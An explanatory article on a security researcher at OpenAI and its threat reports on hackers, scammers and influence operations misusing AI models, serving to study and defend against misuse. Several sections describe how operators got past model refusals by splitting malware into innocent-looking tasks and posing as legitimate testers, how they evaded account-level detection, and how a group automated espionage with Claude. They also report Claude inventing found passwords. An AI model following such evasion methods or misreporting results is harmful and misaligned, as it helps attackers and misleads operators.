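# Michael Flossman and OpenAI's reports on disrupting malicious uses of AI

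## Who is Michael Flossman, and what are OpenAI's threat reports?

Michael Flossman is a security researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He works in threat intelligence, which involves finding out who is behind an attack, how they operate and what they want. He previously led threat intelligence at Lookout, a San Francisco company that sells mobile security software, where he tracked spies who stole data from their targets' phones.

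OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. A threat report describes misuse that a company found on its own service and acted against. The people responsible, whom investigators call threat actors, include hackers, scammers and those who run covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Flossman wrote the October 2024 report with a colleague, Ben Nimmo, and the October 2025 report with six others. Other reports in the series don't list him as an author. All of the reports, including his two, present a team's conclusions.

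### The years at Lookout

Flossman was security research services tech lead when Kerner (2018) interviewed him in January 2018 for *Dark Caracal Targets Android Devices in Global Cyber-Espionage Campaign*. By May he was Head of Threat Intelligence. His author page at Lookout lists eleven articles, all but one about surveillanceware, software that secretly collects data from a phone or computer. One surveillanceware family, ViperRAT, targeted Israeli soldiers, and another, FrozenCell, probably targeted employees of Palestinian agencies.

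The best known of these investigations is Dark Caracal, which Lookout carried out with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. Dark Caracal was their name for a group that had been spying on people since 2012. Lookout's *Dark Caracal* (2018) lists Flossman as a contributor, along with three Lookout colleagues and two people from EFF. Flossman told Kerner that EFF studied the group's desktop programs, Lookout studied its phone software, and both worked on the question of who was responsible.

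The group took real Android apps, mostly messengers such as Signal, WhatsApp and Threema, added spyware that Lookout named Pallas, and offered the altered copies on its own website. It directed people there through WhatsApp messages and links in Facebook groups. The copies still worked as messengers, so victims had little reason to be suspicious. Pallas relied mainly on the permissions people granted when they installed the app, and it exploited no secret flaw in Android. The operators could then switch on the microphone, take photos, read text messages and copy chats from the fake messenger, and the phone sent them its location every two hours. The genuine apps were safe, and EFF told readers that anyone who had downloaded Signal or WhatsApp from Google's official store was almost certainly fine.

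Lookout and EFF found hundreds of gigabytes of data stolen from thousands of victims, including soldiers, journalists, lawyers and doctors, in at least 21 countries. The Android data alone included 486,766 text messages, some with one-time passcodes, and 264,535 files. The researchers could count all this because the operators had left the data open to anyone who found the server.

The same carelessness revealed a location. Lookout's researchers believed a handful of the infected phones were the group's own test devices, because they shared similar email and messenger accounts and held almost no real messages or contacts. Those phones had logged nearby Wi-Fi networks, including one called Bld3F6. A public database of Wi-Fi locations placed networks of that name near the Beirut building of the General Directorate of General Security, a Lebanese intelligence agency. Someone had also logged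 in to the server's administration page from three IP addresses belonging to Lebanon's state-owned telecom company, two of which mapped to just south of the building. Street addresses in the group's domain registrations clustered in the same area.

All of this is better evidence of where the operators were than of who employed them. Lookout wrote only that the agency was likely "associated with or directly supporting" the group, and noted that other groups used the same servers. Years later, Quintin, one of the EFF contributors, described Dark Caracal as hackers for hire in *Tracking the Worlds Dumbest Cyber-Mercenaries*. Flossman told Kerner that earlier researchers had attributed the group's work to Russian state hackers, a security company called Appin and ordinary criminals, and that the group's mix of malware and overlapping servers had helped mislead them.

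Four months after Dark Caracal, Flossman and Andrew Blaich wrote Lookout's *Stealth Mango and Tangelo* (2018), a post about another pair of spying tools. Stealth Mango ran on Android and Tangelo on iPhones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, though Lookout could not tell whether anyone had used Tangelo in this campaign. The campaign targeted government officials, soldiers, diplomats and activists, mainly in Pakistan, Afghanistan, India, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates. Typically, a fake Facebook persona sent the victim a link to an imitation app store.

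According to the full report, to which Flossman also contributed, the operators collected more than 15 gigabytes of data, four-fifths of it images, along with recorded calls and video. Lookout found a letter from US Central Command to an Afghan defense official, travel plans of German and Australian diplomats, and photos of passports taken at or near Kandahar airport. The Western officials had dealt with people whose phones were infected and were not themselves targets. Lookout believed that members of the Pakistani military ran the campaign, with software from a group of freelance developers who advertised at $50 an hour. Most of the evidence again came from an insecure server. Lookout used only publicly accessible files and did not use the passwords it found, since logging in could have broken US computer crime law.

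### At OpenAI

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, described Flossman in October 2024 as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. A year later he was leading its threat intelligence engineering team, according to Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. According to an OpenAI job advertisement, *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, the Threat Intelligence team searches for people who attack the company or misuse its models, and builds the software that investigators need for large cases.

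Nimmo is principal investigator on the Intelligence and Investigations team. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) traces his career through the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which he co-founded, the research firm Graphika and Meta. The October 2024 report therefore paired a malware analyst with a specialist in propaganda, and its contents fall into the same two areas.

Flossman's views on AI are on record only in joint reports, apart from his remarks on a call with reporters in October 2025. He said then that every case OpenAI had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", and that the models had refused requests once these became clearly malicious.

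### The series

OpenAI's first report, in February 2024, covered hackers working for states. A second, in May, covered influence operations, with cases from Russia, China and Israel among others. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) followed in October, with Nimmo and Flossman as its only authors. Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues wrote the next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, in February 2025, and presented OpenAI as the first AI lab to publish such reports. Flossman is not listed as an author of that report or of the June edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). His name reappeared in October 2025, when OpenAI published an update under the same title.

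Author credits became less prominent in OpenAI's threat reports in 2026. The contents page of *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has no entry for authors, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) has no author list (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October.

| Date | Title | Authors | Kinds of case |
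|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* | OpenAI | State-linked hackers |
| May 2024 | *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* | OpenAI | Influence operations |
| October 2024 | *Influence and cyber operations: an update* | Ben Nimmo, Michael Flossman | Hackers, influence operations, gambling spam, a hoax |
| February 2025 | *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* | Ben Nimmo, Albert Zhang, Matthew Richard, Nathaniel Hartley | Scams (the first in the series), influence operations, surveillance |
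| June 2025 | *Disrupting malicious uses of AI: June 2025* | A list without Flossman | Fake job applicants, a task scam, hackers, influence operations |
| October 2025 | *Disrupting malicious uses of AI: an update* | Ben Nimmo, Kimo Bumanglag, Michael Flossman, Nathaniel Hartley, Lotus Ruan, Jack Stubbs, Albert Zhang | Hackers, scams, surveillance proposals, influence operations |
| February 2026 | *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* | OpenAI | Romance and "recovery" scams, influence operations, approaches to US officials |
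| June 2026 | *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* | OpenAI | Two influence operations from China |
| October 2026 | *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* | OpenAI | Influence operations from Russia and Iran |

OpenAI also announces individual cases between its larger reports. In August 2024 it described an Iranian operation that wrote about the US election. In August 2026 it banned Russian accounts that had promoted a dubious think tank. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that some of the researchers the think tank claimed as its own said the affiliation was false. The reports have narrowed over time. The October 2024 report has eleven case studies, while those of June and October 2026 each have two, on one theme.

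### How investigators build a case

A case can start with a tip from outside the company. In May 2024 a source that OpenAI considered credible warned it that SweetSpecter, a group of hackers probably based in China, was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the document inside would have seen a list of error messages while a program installed itself in the background and gave the hackers control of the machine. OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

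Starting from the emails, investigators also examined the servers and other infrastructure behind the campaign and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used it. The people behind those accounts had asked about known software flaws, ways to search for vulnerable systems, and attachment names that would get past email filters. OpenAI banned the accounts and sorted the requests into categories that Microsoft had proposed for describing hackers' use of language models, so that other defenders could compare them with their own cases. The investigators used ChatGPT itself to help translate, sort and summarize the conversations. OpenAI wrote that such tools had cut some steps of an investigation from days to minutes, though people still had to make the judgments.

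OpenAI's investigations can also start from research published by others. In August 2024, Microsoft exposed a set of Iranian propaganda websites under the name STORM-2035. OpenAI looked for related activity on ChatGPT and found accounts that wrote articles for the sites. The same accounts also wrote short comments, which investigators found on X and Instagram. OpenAI passed the details to other companies, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian campaign targeting Scotland that it had already taken down. Nobody had publicly connected that campaign with the websites until OpenAI linked them through ChatGPT's records. The Rwandan case in the same report also began with outside research, by a team at Clemson University.

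In other cases, OpenAI finds the accounts through its own monitoring. This is how it caught Bet Bot, its name for an operation that used its models to run fake sports-fan accounts on X and send people links to gambling sites.

OpenAI usually links an account to an operation by finding a match, such as ChatGPT output posted word for word under a fake persona, or an address used both to register an account and to send phishing emails. Matches with malware tend to be looser. In October 2025 OpenAI described Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a hacking campaign that the security company Trellix had documented. It found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware, and it declined to independently attribute the accounts to North Korea.

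Each case study describes the actor, behavior and completions, in that order. Completions are a model's responses to prompts, and this part covers what the actor asked for and got. OpenAI adapted the scheme from one that Graphika uses for propaganda, where the third item is content. In the Bet Bot case, the actor was a set of accounts that reached OpenAI's models through an Israeli startup. The behavior consisted of fake fans writing a biography, picking a short conversation about soccer, joining in, and then moving to private messages. The completions were the sports comments and gambling pitches. The case study ends with OpenAI's estimate of the activity's impact.

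Putting the actor first is practical because many prompts are grey-zone requests, such as a translation or a code fix, which are harmless or abusive depending on who asks and why. For example, one comment about England's match against Slovakia breaks no rule, but several hundred from one operator, each posted as a different invented fan, are the visible part of a spam network. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns across an account's activity, and says it does so partly to avoid disrupting ordinary users who make identical requests.

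### Why an AI company sees the middle of an operation

In October 2024, Nimmo and Flossman reported a general finding from the cases of OpenAI's first year. Threat actors most often used its models in an intermediate phase, after they had acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they published posts or released malware. In this phase they used ChatGPT to debug code, write biographies for fake people, or turn a talking point into fifty comments. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) also noted that AI was only one step in a broader campaign. Nimmo had already observed in May, in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, that none of the influence operations relied on AI-generated material alone.

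An email provider sees an operation register addresses and a social network sees its finished posts, but an AI company sees its drafts and instructions, which can reveal intentions that never show in public. Members of CyberAv3ngers, a group that others had tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, were known for attacking the controllers that run water systems. In their prompts, they asked for default passwords to other industrial equipment and a list of routers common in Jordan, which gave investigators clues about what the group might target next. A user in the STORM-2035 case asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved how effective Iran was. OpenAI never found the article online, so the prompt is the only evidence that anyone wanted it.

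This finding partly reflects OpenAI's position as a supplier of text, code and images, since people mostly use its models when they need those things. But an operator who wanted a model to plan and run a whole campaign would have left traces in the same records, and OpenAI mostly did not see that in 2024. Later cases include uses that come after the intermediate phase. The Russian operators in the October 2026 report used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior about work already under way, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators' reports may be more useful to an investigator than drafts of campaign material because they cover activity that did not involve the model, though the operators may have misrepresented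 that activity to their superior.

### The limits of a company reporting on itself

OpenAI decides which cases the public hears about. By October 2024, it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year and called its case studies a sample. A year later, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since the reports began. Those totals depend on how many investigators OpenAI has and what it chooses to publish, so they cannot show how common misuse is or whether it is rising.

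OpenAI also cannot directly see what happens outside its own service. Bet Bot's gambling pitches looked like private messages on X, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent them. The Russian operation Stop News asked ChatGPT for video generator prompts, but investigators could not establish which company's generator they were for. A ban does not necessarily end an operation, either. After OpenAI removed the accounts behind one Chinese network, the Philippine news site Philstar found part of it still posting on X. The evidence on scams is even weaker, because much of it is what the scammers typed. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Cambodian group that seemed to be taking in thousands of dollars a day, but said it could not verify the group's figures.

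OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. The reports' hacking cases end with a judgment on whether ChatGPT gave the attackers anything new, and OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, makes that judgment from records outsiders cannot inspect. The conflict was clearest in the June 2026 report. One of the two Chinese operations it described had spread complaints that data centers raise household electricity bills, and accounts connected to the other claimed that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. OpenAI needs data centers and was the target of the second claim, which it called "entirely false". It acknowledged that the public's worries about energy prices were real and that neither campaign had gained much of an audience. It also disclosed, to its own disadvantage, that when a user asked for a concept for a system to monitor online opinion, the model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing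 and managing the data, though no ideas for collecting it.

Outside researchers have corrected OpenAI at least once. In October 2024, OpenAI rated the influence operation Stop News at level three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It chose that level largely because Stop News seemed to have partnerships with websites in Britain. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI described the mistake in its October 2025 report and lowered the rating to two.

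## Did ChatGPT give hackers new capabilities?

From February 2024 to October 2025, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about every group of hackers it described. ChatGPT had saved them some effort, but it had not let them do anything they could not have done with other public resources. The reports call a capability "novel" only if hackers could not have got it from those other resources. This test worked well enough for the models of 2024. By the time OpenAI last applied it, hackers using another company's model had changed how they worked in a way the test was likely to miss.

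### Five groups working for states

The first cases started with Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, which was then tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them tied to governments. Microsoft collected activity from infrastructure it knew such groups used and shared it with OpenAI, which closed the accounts of five groups. The companies published their findings on the same day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) summarizes each group in a sentence, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) has the details.

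Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly for use in Ukraine. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on the country's nuclear program and drafted text for phishing. Crimson Sandstorm, from Iran, wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Of the two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon sought help with scripts and translations, while Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable people and other hackers.

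Microsoft also proposed adding nine categories for requests like these to the catalogs of attack techniques that the nonprofit MITRE maintains for security teams. The categories cover reconnaissance, scripting, software development, social engineering (manipulating people), vulnerability research, preparing the harmful part of an attack, evading detection, bypassing security features, and developing tools and plans. OpenAI has used them to describe hacking cases since October 2024, with some additions, such as one for what hackers do after they break in.

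The categories show what a hacker asked about but not how much the answer helped. A request that saved a hacker a week of programming can be in the same category as a question that any search engine could answer.

### What hackers revealed by asking for help

All three hacking cases in Nimmo and Flossman's October 2024 report began with tips. SweetSpecter, the group that sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees, had previously gone after political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Its ChatGPT requests went well beyond the attack on OpenAI and included subjects that would interest government employees, variations on a job recruitment message, and help finding ways into a prominent carmaker's systems.

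CyberAv3ngers had a record of causing damage. In November 2023 it compromised industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery, at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. A month later an attack cut off water in part of County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. The group's campaigns often depend on default or weak passwords. Much of what it asked ChatGPT for was information that, according to OpenAI, an attacker would once have looked up with a search engine. It also asked for lists of electricity companies in Jordan, for help with code that scanned for vulnerable equipment, and about tools that hackers use once inside a network.

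STORM-0817, an Iranian group, revealed the most to investigators. It was still writing surveillanceware for Android phones, the kind of software Flossman had tracked at Lookout, and its operators pasted their code into ChatGPT and asked for help fixing it. Investigators could tell from the snippets that the program would collect contacts, call logs, screenshots, browsing history, location and files, including files received through WhatsApp. OpenAI considered the malware relatively rudimentary.

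The group also asked for help with a server to receive the stolen data, and its requests revealed the server's software and the web address the group was using for tests. It sought help debugging code meant to collect details of everyone who followed a given Instagram account. The operators appeared to be testing the code on an Iranian journalist who had criticized the government, so the request exposed a likely target of surveillance. In other prompts, they asked for Persian translations of the LinkedIn profiles of people at Pakistan's National Center for Cyber Security.

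OpenAI closed the accounts and gave other companies technical details that could help them recognize the malware. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT use by CyberAv3ngers, Android malware developers* pointed out that the public report included such details even though the malware was unfinished. OpenAI saw STORM-0817's spyware while its developers were still trying to make it work, whereas Lookout had analyzed Pallas and Stealth Mango after they were already on victims' phones.

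In a similar case in February 2025, a tip from an industry partner led OpenAI to accounts that it thought might belong to two North Korean groups, including Emerald Sleet, whose accounts it had closed a year earlier. While debugging code for Macs, an operator revealed web addresses that hosted malicious programs apparently unknown to security companies. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now detect the programs.

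In June 2025 OpenAI described ScopeCreep, its name for a Russian-speaking operator's malware campaign. The operator hid the malware in a fake copy of a tool that draws a crosshair on the screen for video game players, and the malware stole passwords and login data from their browsers. The operator signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account. OpenAI's automated detection still caught the activity. The company hosting the fake tool took it down, and OpenAI saw no sign that the malware had spread widely.

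The same report covered accounts linked to Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two groups that security researchers attribute to China. Some users looked up public information on US Special Operations Command and military satellite equipment. Another wrote code to control a fleet of Android phones that would post and like things on social media. One was researching how to automate penetration testing, which means probing a system for weaknesses by attacking it. In this user's plan, a language model would read the results of a scan, suggest a command, and use the output to suggest the next one. OpenAI described this as research and did not report that the user had got it working.

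### From refused requests to harmless-looking parts

OpenAI's models refused some requests from the beginning. Microsoft noted that the model declined when Salmon Typhoon asked for help developing code with a potentially malicious purpose. By October 2025, hackers had found a way to get around refusals without any special trick.

The clearest example is a Russian-speaking operator, apparently connected to criminal groups, who was building tools to control other people's computers and steal their passwords. ChatGPT refused to write a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The operator then asked for separate pieces of code that also have honest uses: code to convert a program from one format to another, to read data stored by a browser, or to send a file to a chat app. OpenAI believed the operator assembled these pieces into malware elsewhere, where OpenAI could not see the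 result.

These grey-zone requests make the reports' statements about refusals less reassuring. OpenAI wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", but even if that is true, a hacker can still get most of what they want. According to the same case study, the operator used ChatGPT to produce working code for extracting saved browser passwords and secretly replacing text that a user has copied. Whether the model helped seems to have depended partly on how much of the purpose the operator revealed.

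A model that refused every such request would be of little use to programmers, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI instead looks for patterns in an account's activity, which is harder when the work is divided among several accounts. ScopeCreep's operator used many short-lived accounts. The Korean-language accounts in the October 2025 report each kept to a narrow task, such as adapting a browser extension or setting up a private network connection, and many were active only for short periods. An investigator who saw only one of those accounts might have taken its owner for an ordinary developer. OpenAI linked these accounts, but it cannot know how many others it missed.

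### What the test measures

OpenAI's verdicts on the individual cases differ more than its summaries suggest.

| Date | Case | What OpenAI concluded about the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Five state-affiliated groups | Limited, incremental help beyond public tools without AI |
| October 2024 | SweetSpecter | Apparently nothing novel that public resources could not have supplied |
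| October 2024 | CyberAv3ngers | No novel capability; limited, incremental help |
| October 2024 | STORM-0817 | Limited, incremental help |
| February 2025 | Suspected North Korean accounts | Either nothing novel or a refusal |
| June 2025 | ScopeCreep | An attempt to speed up development; the malware's abilities were "not particularly novel" |
| June 2025 | Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda | No evidence of novel capabilities |
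| October 2025 | Russian-speaking operator | No evidence of novel capabilities |
| October 2025 | Korean-language accounts | No evidence of anything beyond what is public |
| October 2025 | Chinese-language accounts | No novel offensive capability; incremental efficiency |

"Limited, incremental help" means that the model added something, and "no novel capability" means only that the addition was not new in kind. In the ScopeCreep case, OpenAI judged the malware's features. Those don't show what the model contributed, because a model can help someone write very ordinary malware that they could not have written alone.

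Evidence from outside the case studies supported OpenAI's 2024 conclusions. In February, OpenAI cited earlier exercises in which it and outside security experts had tried to use GPT-4 for hacking and found that it added little to existing tools. In October, it cited its assessment of a newer model, GPT-4o, and said it had not seen the model materially improve anyone's ability to exploit real-world vulnerabilities. Such tests matter because investigators can't tell from conversations alone what a group would have managed without the model, but the results apply only to the model tested. The 2025 hacking case studies cite no similar tests, and their conclusions are based on what investigators found in the conversations.

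A bigger problem with the comparison to public resources is that almost everything a hacker needs to know is public somewhere. Victims care whether this particular group, with the people and time it had, would have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. For a group like CyberAv3ngers, which has done damage with default passwords, a quick answer to a simple question could matter more than an advanced technique, but OpenAI's test would not count that answer as a new capability.

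OpenAI does concede gains in speed and language, most clearly for the Chinese-language accounts it described in October 2025. These users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, adjusting the tone and vocabulary for each region. They targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought them technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed fine points of encryption but protected their traffic with a single fixed key. It judged that ChatGPT helped them make fewer language errors, write routine code faster and fix problems more quickly. None of these is a new ability, but spies who can write to more people in more languages will probably fool more of them.

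### What the victims' side saw

This case is the best check on OpenAI's account because the security company Volexity studied the same activity using the emails and malware the hackers sent, while OpenAI had their prompts. Volexity calls the group UTA0388 and published its findings in the same month as OpenAI's report.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, Volexity found strong evidence that the group used language models. It also found five versions of the group's malware, which progressed from simple remote control to encrypted communication. OpenAI saw users ask for help with encrypted communication in code that partly matched published descriptions of that malware. Volexity's findings therefore support OpenAI's claim that the users were working on a real campaign and sought ChatGPT's help with their main malware as well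 as their emails.

The accounts differ on the quality of the writing. OpenAI thought the group had become more fluent, though it noticed that the users left implausible contact details in their email signatures. *Attacking Asia with AI*, a later analysis by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, described messages with inconsistent language, invented details and nonsensical passages. CyCraft concluded that nobody had checked the text before sending it, and saw the volume and pace of the attacks as further signs of automation.

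OpenAI had seen a hint of this when its users researched how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, could build a list of targets from web pages and write to each of them automatically. OpenAI could not confirm that they had gone ahead. CyCraft's findings don't prove it either, but they are what one would expect if the group had. If it did, the largest gain was in scale, and it came at least partly from DeepSeek, whose records OpenAI could not see.

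### Hacking after October 2025

In October 2025, Flossman told reporters that ChatGPT had only made hackers more efficient. That was a fair description of the operations OpenAI had disrupted, but not of all hacking at the time. In mid-September, about three weeks before OpenAI published its report, its competitor Anthropic had detected a Chinese espionage group that was using Anthropic's model, Claude, to do most of its hacking.

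Anthropic published its account in November and called the group GTG-1002. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Daily Security Review's *Chinese APT Leveraged Claude AI for Automated Espionage Operation* described a shift from using AI for phishing and writing to using it throughout an operation. The operators got past Claude's refusals by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked innocent, as OpenAI's Russian-speaking user did. They also told Claude that it was working for a security company on a legitimate test.

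This campaign could have counted as nothing new under OpenAI's test. The group relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, and a skilled team could have done all of it by hand. But Claude let a few people target many organizations at once, which would otherwise have needed a team. OpenAI's reports had acknowledged such gains in speed and scale but treated them as minor. The campaign also contradicts another finding of the October 2025 report, that threat actors were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it, because GTG-1002 had built its system around Claude.

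Other hackers have built malware that uses AI while it runs. In a review of malware detected in 2025, Google described QUIETVAULT, which steals login credentials from software developers, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Google had seen it in real operations. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's Gemini model to rewrite itself and avoid detection, but it was still experimental. Both programs used AI after their release, which is later than the intermediate phase in which OpenAI had mostly seen its models used. By 2026 Google was reporting that attackers used AI to help develop malware and ways of exploiting software flaws, and to carry out commands autonomously.

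OpenAI's view of its own models also changed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* gave results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 had solved 27 percent of them in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 percent in November. Practice systems are easier to break into than a defended company network, but because of this trend OpenAI planned as though each new model might help substantially with complex intrusions. In September 2026 it published *Path to Astra: critical capabilities and frontier safeguards*.

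OpenAI has not used its threat reports to update its conclusion about whether ChatGPT gave hackers new capabilities. The February 2026 edition included no separate hacking case, and neither did the June and October editions.

The 2024 conclusion still looks right for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, since the case studies and capability assessments agreed and later evidence concerns stronger models. The October 2025 conclusion is credible for the three groups it covered, one of which Volexity studied independently, but even then it did not accurately describe what hackers could do with AI. Neither conclusion should reassure anyone about the models of late 2026. The reports' account of grey-zone requests has held up better, because stronger models have not made it easier to tell an innocent request from a hostile one. OpenAI says that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse for hacking without severely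 limiting what defenders can do with it.

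## Did AI help covert influence operations reach more people?

AI did not help most of the covert influence operations OpenAI has described reach more people. Operators used ChatGPT to write more posts, in more languages and with fewer mistakes, but few people outside the operations read or shared them. The exceptions, most of them since 2025, reached people through news outlets or through accounts that already had large followings. OpenAI can often see how far an operation spread, but it has not measured whether any operation changed people's minds.

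### How OpenAI measures reach

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company. Researchers who expose an operation rarely know what its operators hoped to achieve, so in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo proposed judging operations by what anyone can observe: how many platforms they use, how many communities they reach, and who repeats their claims.

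| Category | How far the operation spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Corrupt Comment: replies on X attacking the late Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | A2Z: comments on X and Facebook, many of them praising Azerbaijan |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fish Food: pro-Russian posts on X and Telegram |
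| 4 | Mainstream media repeated its claims | Sponsored Discontent: anti-American articles on Latin American news sites |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeated its claims | Dark Clark: a Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | — |

Analysts can use the scale without measuring whether an operation changed its targets' behavior, as Brookings noted in its interview with Nimmo. That makes the scale quick to apply, but a high rating shows only that a claim spread.

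### More posts, few readers

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) described five operations that used AI. Two were Russian. Bad Grammar debugged code for a Telegram bot and wrote short political comments that were posted on Telegram, while Doppelganger wrote comments in five languages and turned news articles into Facebook posts. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, wrote posts in languages including Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. An Iranian group, the International Union of Virtual Media, wrote and translated articles for its website. An Israeli company ran the fifth operation, which OpenAI called Zero Zeno, and wrote articles and comments for several platforms.

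All five operations produced more text than their staff could have written alone, with fewer language errors. Some also replied to their own posts to make them look popular. They still got little genuine engagement, some of it from people calling the posts fake, and OpenAI put no operation above Category 2. The operators also made careless mistakes, such as publishing messages in which the model had refused their requests. In a story carried by the public radio station WFDD, Nimmo said that new technology had not made it easier for the operators to fool people.

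### What AI did for A2Z

A2Z, an operation OpenAI described in October 2024, used AI at almost every step. Its operators, apparently in the United States, used OpenAI's models to invent biographies for fake people, analyze other users' posts, and draft and proofread replies in at least eleven languages. OpenAI identified about 150 accounts on X and Facebook and thought the operation probably had hundreds. Many praised Azerbaijan or defended its human rights record. Others promoted the United Arab Emirates to investors, criticized Donald Trump in the voice of an American liberal, or supported France's National Rally party. This mix of causes suggested that a company was running the accounts for clients.

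OpenAI estimated that an operation the size of A2Z would once have needed a large team, which would have been expensive and at risk of leaks. AI probably removed much of that expense, but the accounts attracted few followers. The most-followed account OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and most had about 20. The most successful Facebook post had 36 reactions. Real people sometimes answered the fake accounts, occasionally to contradict them. OpenAI placed A2Z at the top of Category 2.

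Using AI for so many tasks also made the operation easier to interrupt. After OpenAI banned it in early June 2024, the accounts that investigators had identified stopped posting throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts appeared to come from another company's AI model. In October 2025 OpenAI linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year, and said Anthropic's published account had made the connection possible.

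A2Z therefore depended heavily on a language model, but it did not need OpenAI's for long. The ban interrupted the operation for less than three months, which was useful because elections were under way. A longer interruption would have required several AI companies to recognize the same customer. Even that would not stop an operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, because no company can then cut off access.

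### The 2024 elections and a fake Russian "troll"

By October 2024, OpenAI had found election content in four of the networks it disrupted that year. A2Z and the Iranian operation STORM-2035, which had its own websites, wrote about elections among other subjects. Zero Zeno commented on India's election for less than a day before OpenAI intervened. Only the Rwandan network wrote exclusively about an election. OpenAI put all four in Category 2 and saw none of them go viral or build a lasting audience.

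The Rwandan network may have reached more people through trending hashtags than through engagement with its tweets. It posted thousands of tweets in support of the ruling party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, and some accounts posted hundreds an hour. None of the tweets OpenAI found had ten or more replies, likes or shares. But the network's hashtags were sometimes among the top ten trends on X in Rwanda, so people who didn't follow the accounts could see them. The party's official account, which had more than 300,000 followers, used one of the same hashtags, so outsiders cannot tell how much the AI-written posts helped the hashtags trend.

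The deception that spread furthest among those described in the October 2024 report was a hoax about AI. In June, an account on X posted what looked like an error message caused by running out of ChatGPT credits. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue in support of the Trump administration, so the account appeared to belong to a Russian troll. OpenAI determined that its models could not have produced the message, which contained invalid code and got the model's name wrong. The account's owner, who was probably in the United States, had used ChatGPT earlier, but mostly to pick arguments on subjects such as motorcycles and whether the earth is flat.

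The original post got five reposts and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists began asking questions. OpenAI rated the hoax at the upper end of Category 3, higher than any real influence operation in the report. The company thought the story had appealed to people partly because they already believed that Russian trolls could be laughably inept.

### Engagement that may not be real

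Sneer Review, a probable Chinese operation that OpenAI described in June 2025, looked more popular than most. One of its TikTok videos falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticized Chinese investment, of appearing in a pornographic film. The operators generated 220 comments about the video, which displayed 199, so most of the apparently shocked commenters were probably the operators. The operation's two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and posts by its main X account typically had about 10,000 views. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3 if those figures were authentic, and said it would lower the rating if more evidence showed they were not.

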